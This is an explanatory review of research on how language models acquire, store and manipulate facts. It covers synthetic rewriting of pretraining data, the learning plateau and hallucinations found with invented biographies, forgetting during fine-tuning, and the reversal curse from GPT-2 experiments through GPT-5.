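DatologyAI, the company behind BeyondWeb, sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its researchers trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, and on mixtures of 60% RedPajama and 40% synthetic text. With BeyondWeb's synthetic text, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% over 14 tests, 7.1 points higher than with RedPajama alone. BeyondWeb also beat the rewritten part of Nemotron-CC by 2.6 points.

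These numbers don't isolate the effect of rewriting, because BeyondWeb's source was a high-quality selection of pages from DCLM, which was already better text than RedPajama. One of the company's baselines gives a cleaner comparison. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to turn RedPajama pages into questions and answers, a method that an earlier paper introduced as WRAP. The original and rewritten text both came from RedPajama, and the total number of tokens was the same.

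| Training text | 1 billion parameters: average | MMLU | 3 billion parameters: average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama alone | 50.7 | 31.5 | 53.5 | 33.8 |
| 60% RedPajama, 40% RedPajama rewritten as questions and answers | 52.5 | 32.7 | 55.3 | 35.0 |
| 60% RedPajama, 40% BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 35.5 | 60.8 | 37.7 |

Rewriting alone raised the average by 1.8 points at both sizes and MMLU by 1.2, much less than the gain with BeyondWeb's better source pages and more varied rewriting. The smaller gain is similar to Nvidia's, and the company behind BeyondWeb had no reason to exaggerate the gain from a competing baseline.

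DatologyAI also found that using a rewriting model larger than 3 billion parameters brought little further improvement, and that the quality of the rewriting model did not predict the quality of its text. This supports Allen-Zhu and Li's claim in Part 3.1 that a small model is good enough. Using several rewriting strategies was essential to keep improving over trillions of tokens of training, which fits the biography result, though mixing strategies also varies the format and content of the text.

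### Cleaner text, more questions or more repetition

Rewriting changes more than the wording, and each of the other changes could explain the higher scores.

One effect of rewriting is cleaner text. A filter discards a badly written page along with any facts on it, whereas rewriting can make the page usable. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), training on a mixture of filtered original pages and rewritten ones matched or beat training on twice as much high-quality web text. In the best mixtures, only 18.3% of the added documents also appeared in their original form. The other 81.7% came from low-quality pages that the filter would normally have excluded, so they gave the model new content instead of a second wording of text it had already read.

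*RePro* (2025) tested this directly with models of 400 million parameters. It used a rewriting model trained to improve web pages while keeping their meaning. Rewriting only the pages outside the high-quality set, so that no page appeared in two versions, still gave 77.2% of the full gain. So at most about a quarter of the improvement can come from reading the same page in different words, and some of that quarter may be due to having more good text. But cleaner text can't be the whole explanation, because Nvidia's high-quality pages were already clean and rewriting them still seemed to help a little.

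Rewriting also changes the format. Most benchmarks consist of questions, so a model that has read billions of questions with answers may do better partly because it knows the format. The rewritten text in Nemotron-CC-HQ consists entirely of question-and-answer pairs, and the model trained on that dataset scored 2.6 points higher on MMLU than the model trained only on pages the classifiers had selected. In the controlled experiment, rewriting in a mixture of forms raised MMLU by only 0.2 points. DatologyAI found that matching the style of the text to later use helped, but that the benefit levelled off quickly as the share of conversational text grew. Reading questions with answers may also lead the model to store facts so that a question can retrieve them, as mixed training did with the biographies. A benchmark average doesn't separate this effect from practice with the format.

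Finally, rewriting may increase exposures, the number of times a fact occurs in the training text, because condensed text fits more facts into the same number of tokens. Mistral NeMo's condensed passages totaled 158 billion tokens, from 451 billion tokens of source text. Part of the reduction comes from output that Nvidia discarded, but each fact probably still occurs more often per trillion tokens of condensed text. Extra repetition did not help with the biographies, but it could matter a lot more on the web, where a rare fact may occur only once or twice.

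None of the benchmark comparisons can separate these explanations from the biography mechanism, in which varied wording makes the model link a fact to a name. To tell them apart, researchers have to know which facts appeared in a model's training data and how often.

### New Wikipedia articles and the Llama-2 models

Part 3.1 cites *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* as confirmation of its results. In that study, Jiang and colleagues continued pretraining the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about the year 2023. The models had probably seen few of these facts before. A language model generated roughly five questions per article. The researchers tested the models on questions about 256 films and trained them on the articles and questions about 1,720 other films.

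| Training | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Articles about the test films | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then questions about the other films | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All articles and the questions about the other films, mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Articles and questions about the other films, then articles about the test films | 45.4% | 62.7% |
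| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

The third row is the usual order of training. By then the models could predict the articles almost perfectly, yet the smaller one answered only 30.3% of the questions exactly, compared with 72.2% when it was given the article. Keeping the test articles in the training data during the question phase did not improve the result, so forgetting was not the cause. A typical problem was a sentence such as "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame", which doesn't mention the film. The model has to infer from the context that the film is *Oppenheimer*, much as the GPT-2 models had to link an employer to a name that appeared only at the start of the biography.

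So models trained on natural text also show a gap between reciting facts and answering questions about them, but a smaller one. Jiang and colleagues point out that training on questions afterwards still helped a little, whereas it was ineffective in Part 3.1. They think this is because Llama-2 had already been trained on varied documents and questions, and so had learned to some extent how to retrieve facts.

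They also tested the models on the invented biographies. The smaller Llama-2 model answered 2.9% of the questions correctly before reading the biographies and 29.6% after ordinary continued pretraining on them. A copy that had first trained on articles from 2023 and questions about other subjects reached 58.1%. Since those questions had nothing to do with the invented people, the model must have learned something general about how to store facts for later questions.

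The study varies when the model sees questions, so it supports Part 3.1's advice to include them earlier, as does the study by Zhang and colleagues. It doesn't test the advice to rewrite text, because it never compares one wording of an article with several.

### Invented biographies inside a web corpus

The paraphrased biographies in *Hubble* come closer to testing the effect of wording. Each has nine attributes in a fixed order, and the developers randomly chose how many copies of each biography to insert into the web text, from none to 256. The inserted text, which also includes book passages and test questions, makes up 0.08% of the 100 billion training tokens, so nearly all the text the models read was natural. For the paraphrase models, the developers replaced the identical copies with the same number of different paraphrases. This kept the number of exposures the same, which the benchmark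 comparisons could not ensure.

When the prompt contained a person's other details and the model had to choose the missing one from a list, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on identical copies was right every time, and the paraphrase model was right 89% of the time. When the prompt contained only the name, the paraphrase model did better than the identical-copy model, at least for biographies with many copies. This advantage is more impressive because the prompts used the wording of the original template (such as "Dora Sloan is an alumni of"), which favoured the models trained on exactly that wording. But the developers did not fine-tune their models on questions, which was an essential step in Part 3.1.

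Variety did not help when the developers inserted paraphrases of MMLU questions with their answers. Both paraphrase models did no better than chance on the original questions. One possible reason is that each answer is only the letter of the correct option, and linking a long question to a letter is quite different from linking a person's name to an employer.

The order of the facts seems to matter in natural pretraining too. In the models trained on identical copies, a prompt with only the name and nationality generally worked less well for details that came later in the biography, except for email addresses and long identification codes. The birth date, which came first, had a similar advantage in the GPT-2 models. The Hubble developers suggest a simpler explanation, that a short prompt differs more from the original text when the requested detail comes late in the biography. Both explanations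 could be right, since a model that has learned to rely on the preceding sentences will do worse when they are missing.

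## When facts are learned during training

*How do language models learn facts?* tests models throughout training, whereas most of the experiments so far tested them only after training had ended. It examines when models learn facts about particular people and what speeds up that learning. Nicolas Zucchet of ETH Zürich wrote the paper with five co-authors at Google DeepMind, outside the *Physics of Language Models* series. Their version of the invented biographies lets them measure a model's knowledge at any point in training with little computation.

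### Knowing a person and knowing the statistics

Testing a model with questions would have required fine-tuning a copy of it at every stage of training, so the researchers instead wrote each sentence with the person's full name and the type of attribute before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics". Predicting "Statistics" therefore tests recall. They prepared 25 templates per attribute and, for each person, set aside five for testing, so the model has never read the test sentences. Each time a person comes up during training, the program writes a new biography with different templates in a different order. This gives the variety that the models in Part 3.1 needed.

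The researchers measure the loss on the attribute values alone. A model can lower this loss a long way without knowing anything about James. It only has to learn that such a sentence ends in one of 100 majors, all equally common, and give each a probability of 1%, which costs log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. The best possible loss for a model that knows the overall distribution of values but nothing about individuals is the average over the six attributes,

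L₀ = (1/6) · Σₐ log₂ Nₐ,

where Nₐ is the number of possible values of attribute a. The program chooses among 800 cities for the birthplace and again for the current location, 200 universities, 100 majors, 500 companies and about 75,000 birth dates, so L₀ is about 9.8 bits. The researchers call this the no-knowledge baseline. A model with a lower loss must have stored something about individuals, and perfect knowledge would bring the loss to zero.

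### Three phases

The standard model has 44 million parameters and trains for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, so with 64,000 people, each appears about 32 times. Training has three phases. Very early, the model learns which values each attribute can take, and the loss drops to the baseline. The loss then plateaus, with accuracy on the attributes near zero. Finally, it falls below the baseline as the model gradually links people to their attributes.

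The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people, in populations from 4,000 to 256,000. With twice as many people, each person comes up half as often, so the plateau ends after roughly the same number of biographies per person. This supports a statistical explanation, that the model has to read several biographies of James before there is enough evidence that his major is always the same. The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent model, which carries a running memory through the text and has no attention.

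### What changes inside the model during the plateau

A Transformer, the architecture of GPT-2 and most other language models, alternates two kinds of layer. An attention layer lets each token collect information from earlier tokens, and weights determine how much comes from each. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. Earlier studies of factual recall found that the first attention layer gathers the parts of a name at the name's last token, feed-forward layers look up facts about that person, and a late attention layer moves the requested fact to the position where the model uses it.

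Training corrects a wrong prediction by sending an error signal back along these paths. If the model does not yet attend to the name when it predicts the major, most of the signal goes to irrelevant words, so the feed-forward layers learn very little about James. The researchers therefore suspected that the plateau is the time the model needs to build the attention part of the mechanism.

They tested this by transplanting attention from one model to another. They saved snapshots of a reference model during training, then trained a second model from the same starting parameters, replacing its attention weights with those that one of the snapshots produced on the same text. The second model generally learned faster with weights from later snapshots, and weights from after the plateau eliminated its plateau. Weights from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that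 stage, the reference model attends mostly to the words that indicate the type of attribute, which is enough to reach the baseline but draws attention away from the name. Attention to the name then rises throughout the plateau. This rise is only a correlation, so the transplant is stronger evidence.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a much simpler task mathematically. The model has to find the one relevant token among T tokens, each a list of d numbers, and apply a fixed transformation to it. At first the model spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token contributes only 1/T of the input and the transformation improves slowly. Attention can't improve until the transformation is partly right, but after that each speeds up the other and the loss drops sharply. The time to leave the plateau is approximately

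(√d · T / 2) · ln(ε · √d · T),

where leaving means that the loss has fallen to a fraction 1 − ε of its starting value. If the relevant token appears B times in the same text, T/B replaces T and the plateau shortens accordingly. Small Transformers showed the same tendencies, though the plateau grew at different rates with T and d.

### Uneven exposure and a warm-up schedule

If the model builds its recall mechanism on a few people and can then use it for everyone, showing some people more often should help. *How do language models learn facts?* tests this by choosing the i-th person with a probability proportional to i^(−α). With α = 0 everyone is equally frequent, and a larger α makes the distribution more uneven. For example, with 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the most frequent person would appear about 23,000 times over the 16,000 steps and the least frequent about 10 times. With α = 0, each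 person would appear about 32 times.

The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. At higher α it grew longer again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people. But uneven exposure slows the last phase, since the model takes longest to learn the rarest people and there are many of them. The best α for the final result was higher when training was short or the population large, because the plateau then takes up more of the training time. The celebrities of Part 3.1 probably helped the minority partly by shortening the plateau.

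The two phases benefit from different data, so the researchers changed the data during training. In their warm-up schedule, the model first trains on a subset of the people and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, it reached 94.92% accuracy. For comparison, a model trained only on 83,000 people learned 97.72% of their attributes, or 63.26% of the attributes of the full population. The researchers searched only a coarse grid of schedules, so better ones may exist, and they ran each setting only once.

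Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found that balanced data sped up learning on a different task, the opposite of the biography study's result. They trained 163-million-parameter models on web text plus a small share of synthetic comparisons, such as which of two countries has the larger area. With 0.1% synthetic text, the models first tended to choose the country they had read about more often, then the one in a particular position in the sentence, and finally the correct one. When the researchers made all countries about equally frequent, the first tendency weakened and the models learned the task sooner. The paper cites the biography study as showing that balanced data shortens the plateau, which reverses that study's result.

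The difference probably arises because how often a country is mentioned is a clue to its area. Larger countries get more mentions, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and mentions, so choosing the more familiar name often gives the right answer. The biographies offer no such shortcut, because how often a person appears is unrelated to their employer. Chan and colleagues also had to select different web text to even out the mentions, which may have changed more than the frequencies.

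### Following facts through pretraining on natural text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with educational web pages. A model of 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less, and accuracy rose steadily only above 30%. Longer training did not help. At a 20% share, accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, which included about 3,000 biographies of each person. In a corpus of only biographies, about 25 per person had been enough for a model to learn about the 83,000 people above.

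Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited size. Parameters that store biographies can't also predict web text, and when biographies make up less than a certain share of the training data, using those parameters for web text lowers the total loss more. Larger models start storing biographies at smaller shares. The remedies they tested increase the model's exposure to each fact, either by keeping only a random subset of the people or by adding condensed versions of the text. So we can't infer how many exposures a fact needs in web data from the number that ends the plateau in a corpus of only biographies.

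*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested saved checkpoints of OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model trained on natural text, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. In English, accuracy reached about 80% after 50,000 steps (209 billion tokens) and hardly rose over the next 350,000. The study also counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each fact. Across all languages, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the chance of a correct answer was weak at 10,000 steps but reached 0.95 at 30,000.

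This study doesn't report a long flat stretch before English accuracy rises. That doesn't contradict the biography result, since web text is very uneven and we would expect a short plateau. The model would also learn facts with different frequencies at different times, so its average accuracy would rise smoothly even if it learned each fact suddenly.

The early levelling-off may also depend on the choice of facts. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects. The model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training, and it learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can happen. Each exposure to a fact slightly raises its probability, and forgetting then reduces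 the gain until the next exposure.

A model therefore has to see a fact often enough to learn it faster than it forgets it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) estimated how often by inserting paraphrases of invented texts while pretraining a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, and adjusting their number as training went on. For the model to reliably acquire the knowledge in one text, paraphrases of that text had to make up about 0.003% of its training tokens. The measure of knowledge was very noisy, and the figure applies to one model.

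Chan and colleagues also found the three tendencies in the OLMo-2 models, which were not trained on synthetic comparisons. The 32-billion-parameter model began to compare countries' areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never did, and kept choosing by position.

### Confident answers about people the model has never met

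A well-calibrated model that reads an unfamiliar name should use the overall distribution and give each of the 100 majors a probability of 1%, so its loss on unseen people would equal the baseline. If it instead gives 90% to one wrong major and spreads the rest evenly, the correct major gets about 0.1%, and the loss on that attribute rises from 6.6 to about 10 bits. A loss above the baseline therefore indicates confident wrong answers, which *How do language models learn facts?* counts as hallucinations.

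The researchers tested the model on 16,000 people whom they had kept out of the training data. The loss on these people rose above the baseline shortly after the plateau, just as the model began to learn facts about the people in the training data. This may be because the mechanism that looks up facts by name also returns something for names it has never processed. The model was less confident about unseen people than about those it had trained on, so its confidence could help detect errors about the unseen ones. The researchers regard this experiment as preliminary.

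### What new people do to stored facts

The model begins fine-tuning on new people with these confident errors, and the fine-tuning damages what it already knows. The researchers took a model that had learned 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 16,000 new ones. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. The model still got some of the old attributes right even when its loss was close to the baseline. Mixing biographies of the original people into the new data (replay) reduced the final damage but did not prevent the initial drop.

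The attention weights barely changed during fine-tuning, so the model could still locate the name. The researchers reproduced the collapse in a small network without attention that stored 8,192 random key-value pairs. This suggests that learning new pairs overwrites old ones in the feed-forward layers.

Fine-tuning did much less damage when the model had already seen the people involved. In a population of 128,000 with 8,000 celebrities, the model had learned about half of the attributes of the other 120,000 people. Fine-tuning on those 120,000 raised this to nearly 70% without a sudden loss of knowledge. Models trained on natural text also seem to need earlier exposure. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models that continued pretraining on updated documents learned little about entities that had been rare in their original training data. When a 1-billion-parameter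 LLaMA made 100 passes over the documents, its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although the loss never rose again.

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 120,000 invented people and held back a sixth of them for later training. Their models also learned facts about the new people quickly and forgot those about the old ones. A common remedy, which penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for the old data, slowed the forgetting but led to the same end state. Replay, which mixes old data into the later training, worked better, even when the old data made up only 10% of the mixture. Replaying one biography of every original person preserved more than replaying two biographies of half of them.

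Learning new facts can make a model trained on natural text lose some of the facts it knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 questions the models could already answer and 8,000 they couldn't. Accuracy on other facts the models had known fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but stayed stable when the researchers left out the unknown facts. They reduced the drop to about 2 points with self-distillation, which adds a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself.

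To find the cause, they also taught a model up to a million invented places, each with a country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, and others had random identifiers. Learning a million facts lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the identifiers. If the model had run out of room, both should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. With 10,000 facts, the more closely the model's activations for the new names resembled those for real cities, the larger the loss, which rose steadily from 2.1 points for identifiers to 10.3 for realistic names.

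This may explain why forgetting is so severe with the biographies. The program builds all names from the same few thousand first, middle and last names, so each new person shares parts of their name with many people the model was trained on earlier.

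## Comparing, classifying and searching backwards over stored facts

A model that can give Anya's birth date may still be unable to use it for anything else. In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li studied four ways of using stored facts, which they call knowledge manipulation.

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | In what year was Anya born? | 1996 |
| Classification | Was Anya born in an even month? | Yes (October) |
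| Comparison | Was Anya born later in the year than Sabrina? | Yes (October against September) |
| Inverse search | Who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, NJ? | Anya Briar Forger |

For classification and comparison, the researchers used GPT-2 models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person. These models could already give the birth date of nearly every test person and the major of 98% of them, so any failure had to come from using the facts rather than recalling them. As in Part 3.1, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about some people and tested them on others.

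### Retrieving part of a fact

A model that had read the varied biographies could state two facts in a row almost perfectly. But when the biographies always named the employer before the city of work, the model did well if it gave the employer first and badly if it had to start with the city, because it had linked the city to the employer.

Models could also struggle to give part of a fact. Some that stated full birth dates correctly still failed when asked only for the year. The biographies write dates as "October 2, 1996", so during pretraining the model always predicts the year after reading the month and day, never directly from the name. It therefore has to write the month and day before it can give the year. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest a possible remedy, multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one.

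### Classifying and comparing facts

The researchers tested classification and comparison on birth months and majors. They gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, such as 28 for Communications and 99 for Music, and asked the models which of two people had the luckier major and by how much.

One set of models was trained to answer directly. For another set, half of the training examples included a hint, a very short chain of thought that states the relevant fact before the answer, as in "October. Yes." The second set was tested both with and without hints. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people. Guessing means always giving the most common answer.

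| Question | Guessing | No hints | Hints in training only | Hints in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Difference between two birth months | 8.3% | 67.2% | 63.0% | 95.4% |
| Remainder when the major's score is divided by 5 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 99.3% |
| Whose major has the higher score? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
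| Difference between two majors' scores | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

The models learned very slowly without hints. Although there are only 12 months to sort into even and odd, a model trained on 10,000 people answered 75.9% of these questions correctly, compared with 94.2% for a model that wrote the month first. Training with hints hardly helped a model that had to answer without them. Fine-tuning the model beforehand on plain questions such as "What major did Anya study?" didn't help much either.

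The models could, however, learn a new label for a fact. A model without hints gave the correct score for a person's major 91.7% of the time (28 for Communications, for example). But a model asked for the remainder when that score is divided by 5 was right less than a third of the time.

Allen-Zhu and Li write that models barely beat guessing at ranking majors even with 2.5 million training samples, but a larger experiment of theirs gave better results. With 5 million invented people and a model 5.5 times the size of the small GPT-2, ranking accuracy without hints reached about 70%, or 73% if the model had first been fine-tuned to answer plain questions. Only accuracy at finding the difference between two scores stayed near chance, at 1.2% without that fine-tuning and 3.8% with it. Comparing stored facts without hints is therefore extremely inefficient to learn, but not always impossible.

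### Why writing the fact down helps

A hint splits the question into two tasks that the model can already do or easily learn. The model first recalls the month from the name, as in ordinary knowledge extraction. It then decides whether the month now in the text is even, which requires learning only 12 cases.

If this is right, the accuracy with hints should depend almost entirely on how often the model writes the correct fact. Let h be that share and g the accuracy of guessing. A model that always uses a correct hint properly and otherwise guesses will score

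h + (1 − h) · g.

After training on 10,000 people, the model wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time, so the formula predicts 95.5% accuracy at classifying months as even or odd. The measured accuracy was 94.2%. Subtracting one person's month from another's requires two correct hints, so h² replaces h in the formula. With h = 78.1% and g = 8.3%, the prediction is 64.2%, and the model scored 61.5%. Nearly all its mistakes with hints therefore came from recalling the wrong month.

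Without a hint, the network has to look up the month and apply the rule before it writes its first word. Since a late attention layer retrieves the month, too few layers may remain to apply the rule. When Allen-Zhu and Li added only extra tokens, by putting a row of dots before the answer, the results hardly changed.

The difficulty concerns facts stored in a model's parameters. When the information is in the prompt, models can do many steps without writing them out. GPT-4, for example, could say whether the sum of two small numbers in a prompt was even without writing the sum.

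### Searching backwards

Every biography in the ordinary versions of the corpus starts with the person's name. For inverse search, the researchers gave the model one or more attributes and asked for the first or full name. A birth date alone can fit several people, but all six attributes together almost always identify one.

Even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for the first name, accuracy on the test people was close to zero. It remained close to zero in all 16 versions of the corpus, in larger models and with millions of people. Mixing inverse questions about half of the people into pretraining did not help, although mixed training had worked well for ordinary questions.

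Accuracy improved only when the researchers reordered the pretraining text so that some facts came before the first mention of the name. One version of the biography began "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and gave the name in the second sentence, while another gave the name at the end. The question then follows the order of the text, so it no longer requires a backward search.

Repeating the full name in every sentence was not enough to make backward search work, even though the later repetitions come after some of the facts. This is probably because the model has already read the name at the start and can copy it, so it never needs to work out the name from the facts.

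A hint doesn't solve the problem, because the hint the model needs is the name itself. GPT-4 could still find the Bible verse before a given one by writing the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the text for the new number. This works because web pages print verse numbers both before and after the verses. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore suggest adding line numbers to important documents before pretraining.

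### Why training stores a fact in one direction

The training loss explains most of the difficulty of recalling a name from a date. When the name comes first in the training text, the loss contains the term −log₂ p(date | name), so training makes the date more likely after the name. The loss contains no term for p(name | date), because the model never has to predict the name after reading the date.

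In principle, the forward links contain the answer. By Bayes' rule,

p(name | date) = p(date | name) · p(name) / Σₙ p(date | n) · p(n),

where the sum runs over every person n. But to use the rule, the model would have to look up the birth dates of all 100,000 people and compare them with the one in the question. Its lookup mechanism starts from one name at a time.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) includes a proof that, in a simplified model, training on forward facts fills one block of a weight matrix but leaves the block that would hold the reversed facts at zero, so the correct reversed answer has no advantage over the wrong ones.

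### The reversal curse

A separate group, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), reported the same failure in *The Reversal Curse* a few days before Part 3.2 appeared. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts gave the name first and others the description first, and all 30 paraphrases of a fact kept the same order. The table shows how often the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave the exact answer.

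| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the fine-tuning facts gave the name first, a model shown the description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name, so fine-tuning had left no detectable link from description to name. The researchers tried a larger dataset and other training settings, and also included facts about other people in both orders in case the model could learn the general pattern, but none of this helped. Models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

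This experiment complements Part 3.2. Berglund and colleagues taught new facts by fine-tuning large models already pretrained on natural text, while Allen-Zhu and Li used smaller models but controlled all of their pretraining.

Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on real facts about 1,000 celebrities. It named their parents 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. The researchers suspect this is because few web pages mention the parent before the celebrity. They call the evidence tentative because they didn't know what GPT-4 had been trained on.

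### Training in both directions

The obvious remedy is to train the model to predict in the missing direction too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text in both normal and reversed word order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained on the same number of tokens. They also did better on standard tasks than ordinary models trained on the same text, though seeing it in both directions doubled the number of training tokens.

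Models trained to fill gaps in text have an advantage, since a gap can fall on the name as easily as on the date. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which is trained this way, and 0% for Llama. A fine-tuning method designed to avoid the problem raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. These results weaken the argument in Part 3.2 that bidirectional models can't help, which Allen-Zhu and Li based on their BERT-like model's poor performance on ordinary questions about the biographies.

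These remedies seem to teach the model a second, reversed fact rather than a single fact that it can use in either direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two gap-filling methods on four reversal benchmarks. Reversal worked only when training made the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Probes and comparisons of the model's activations suggested that it had stored the two directions as separate entries. The training text or method therefore has to supply the reverse direction for every fact that someone may want to look up that way.

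A model is sometimes right not to reverse a sentence. For example, "Tom Cruise is an actor" doesn't imply that any given actor is Tom Cruise. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task using pairs of inverse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of", and counts a reversal only when the original fact implies it.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

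Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 between June and September 2023 on people from Wikipedia whose birth dates it could state 99% of the time. They asked whether one person was born earlier than another and told it to answer yes or no, so that it could not write the dates first. It was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950. For those born between 1900 and 1910, it was right 52.3% of the time, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer (54.5%). It corrected such mistakes in the examples where it wrote the dates first.

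Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next one 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. In May 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 and Llama-3 still failed on individual examples of classification, comparison and inverse search.

More recent open models still have trouble comparing facts without writing them out first. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and also asked for each river's length. Comparing a model's own numbers gave the right answer considerably more often than asking it directly, and the smallest models' direct answers were barely better than chance.

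The models often relied on the order of the names instead. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model preferred. The models also favored popular items. Larger models used their numbers more, and chain of thought made models of all sizes do so, which narrowed the gap between them. These models were trained on natural text and show the same pattern as Part 3.2, though a 32-billion-parameter model is small by the standards of 2026.

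Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the text that preceded it in the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. The researchers asked direct questions, which follow the order of the article, and reverse questions, which reverse it. Without a reasoning trace, GPT-5 could answer direct questions for 82.9% of its stored facts and reverse questions for 74%. With reasoning, these figures rose by 12 and 19 points, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2.

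A 9-point gap is much smaller than the 46-point gap between GPT-4's answers about parents and about children, but the questions differ too much for a direct comparison. Wikipedia's more prominent facts probably appear on the web in both orders, whereas few pages name a celebrity's mother before the celebrity. Better coverage could explain the smaller gap without any change in how models store facts.

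Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that models have stored the link in both directions but fail to recall it, though answering these questions may only require the forward link. If the options include Oasis, a model can recall where Oasis played their first gig and check whether this matches the question. A model may be able to do the same in a reasoning trace by writing down likely candidates and checking each one.

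Reasoning also helps with questions that need no intermediate step. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had stored but could not state directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes such gains to two effects. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, and related facts in the trace make the right one easier to retrieve. The first effect contrasts with the result with dots in Part 3.2, but those tests used small models trained only on the biographies and questions about them.

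### Whether pretraining has to teach these skills

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that fine-tuning can't efficiently teach a model to do even one step of manipulation without chain of thought. A model that can already extract the facts can still learn to manipulate them with chain of thought. Their models first saw chain-of-thought hints during fine-tuning, and examples about 10,000 people were enough to raise accuracy at classifying months as even or odd above 94%.

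Examples in pretraining seem to matter when models answer without writing out intermediate steps. Chan and colleagues varied the share of country comparisons in a pretraining corpus of 1.1 billion tokens. With none, or with 0.01%, their small models never learned to compare areas and kept choosing by position. With 0.1%, the correct method appeared after about 2,500 steps, and with 1% within the first 1,000. But at about 20 tokens per sentence, 0.1% of the corpus holds roughly 50,000 comparisons, while 215 countries form only about 23,000 pairs, so the models may have memorised many of the comparisons, as the researchers acknowledge.

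*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives some indirect support. After fine-tuning on invented facts, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two of them without chain of thought, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. Facts from pretraining may be easier to use without chain of thought because they appeared in many contexts during training. More generally, *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the length of task leading models can do without writing out their reasoning, measured by how long people need, has doubled about every year since 2019.

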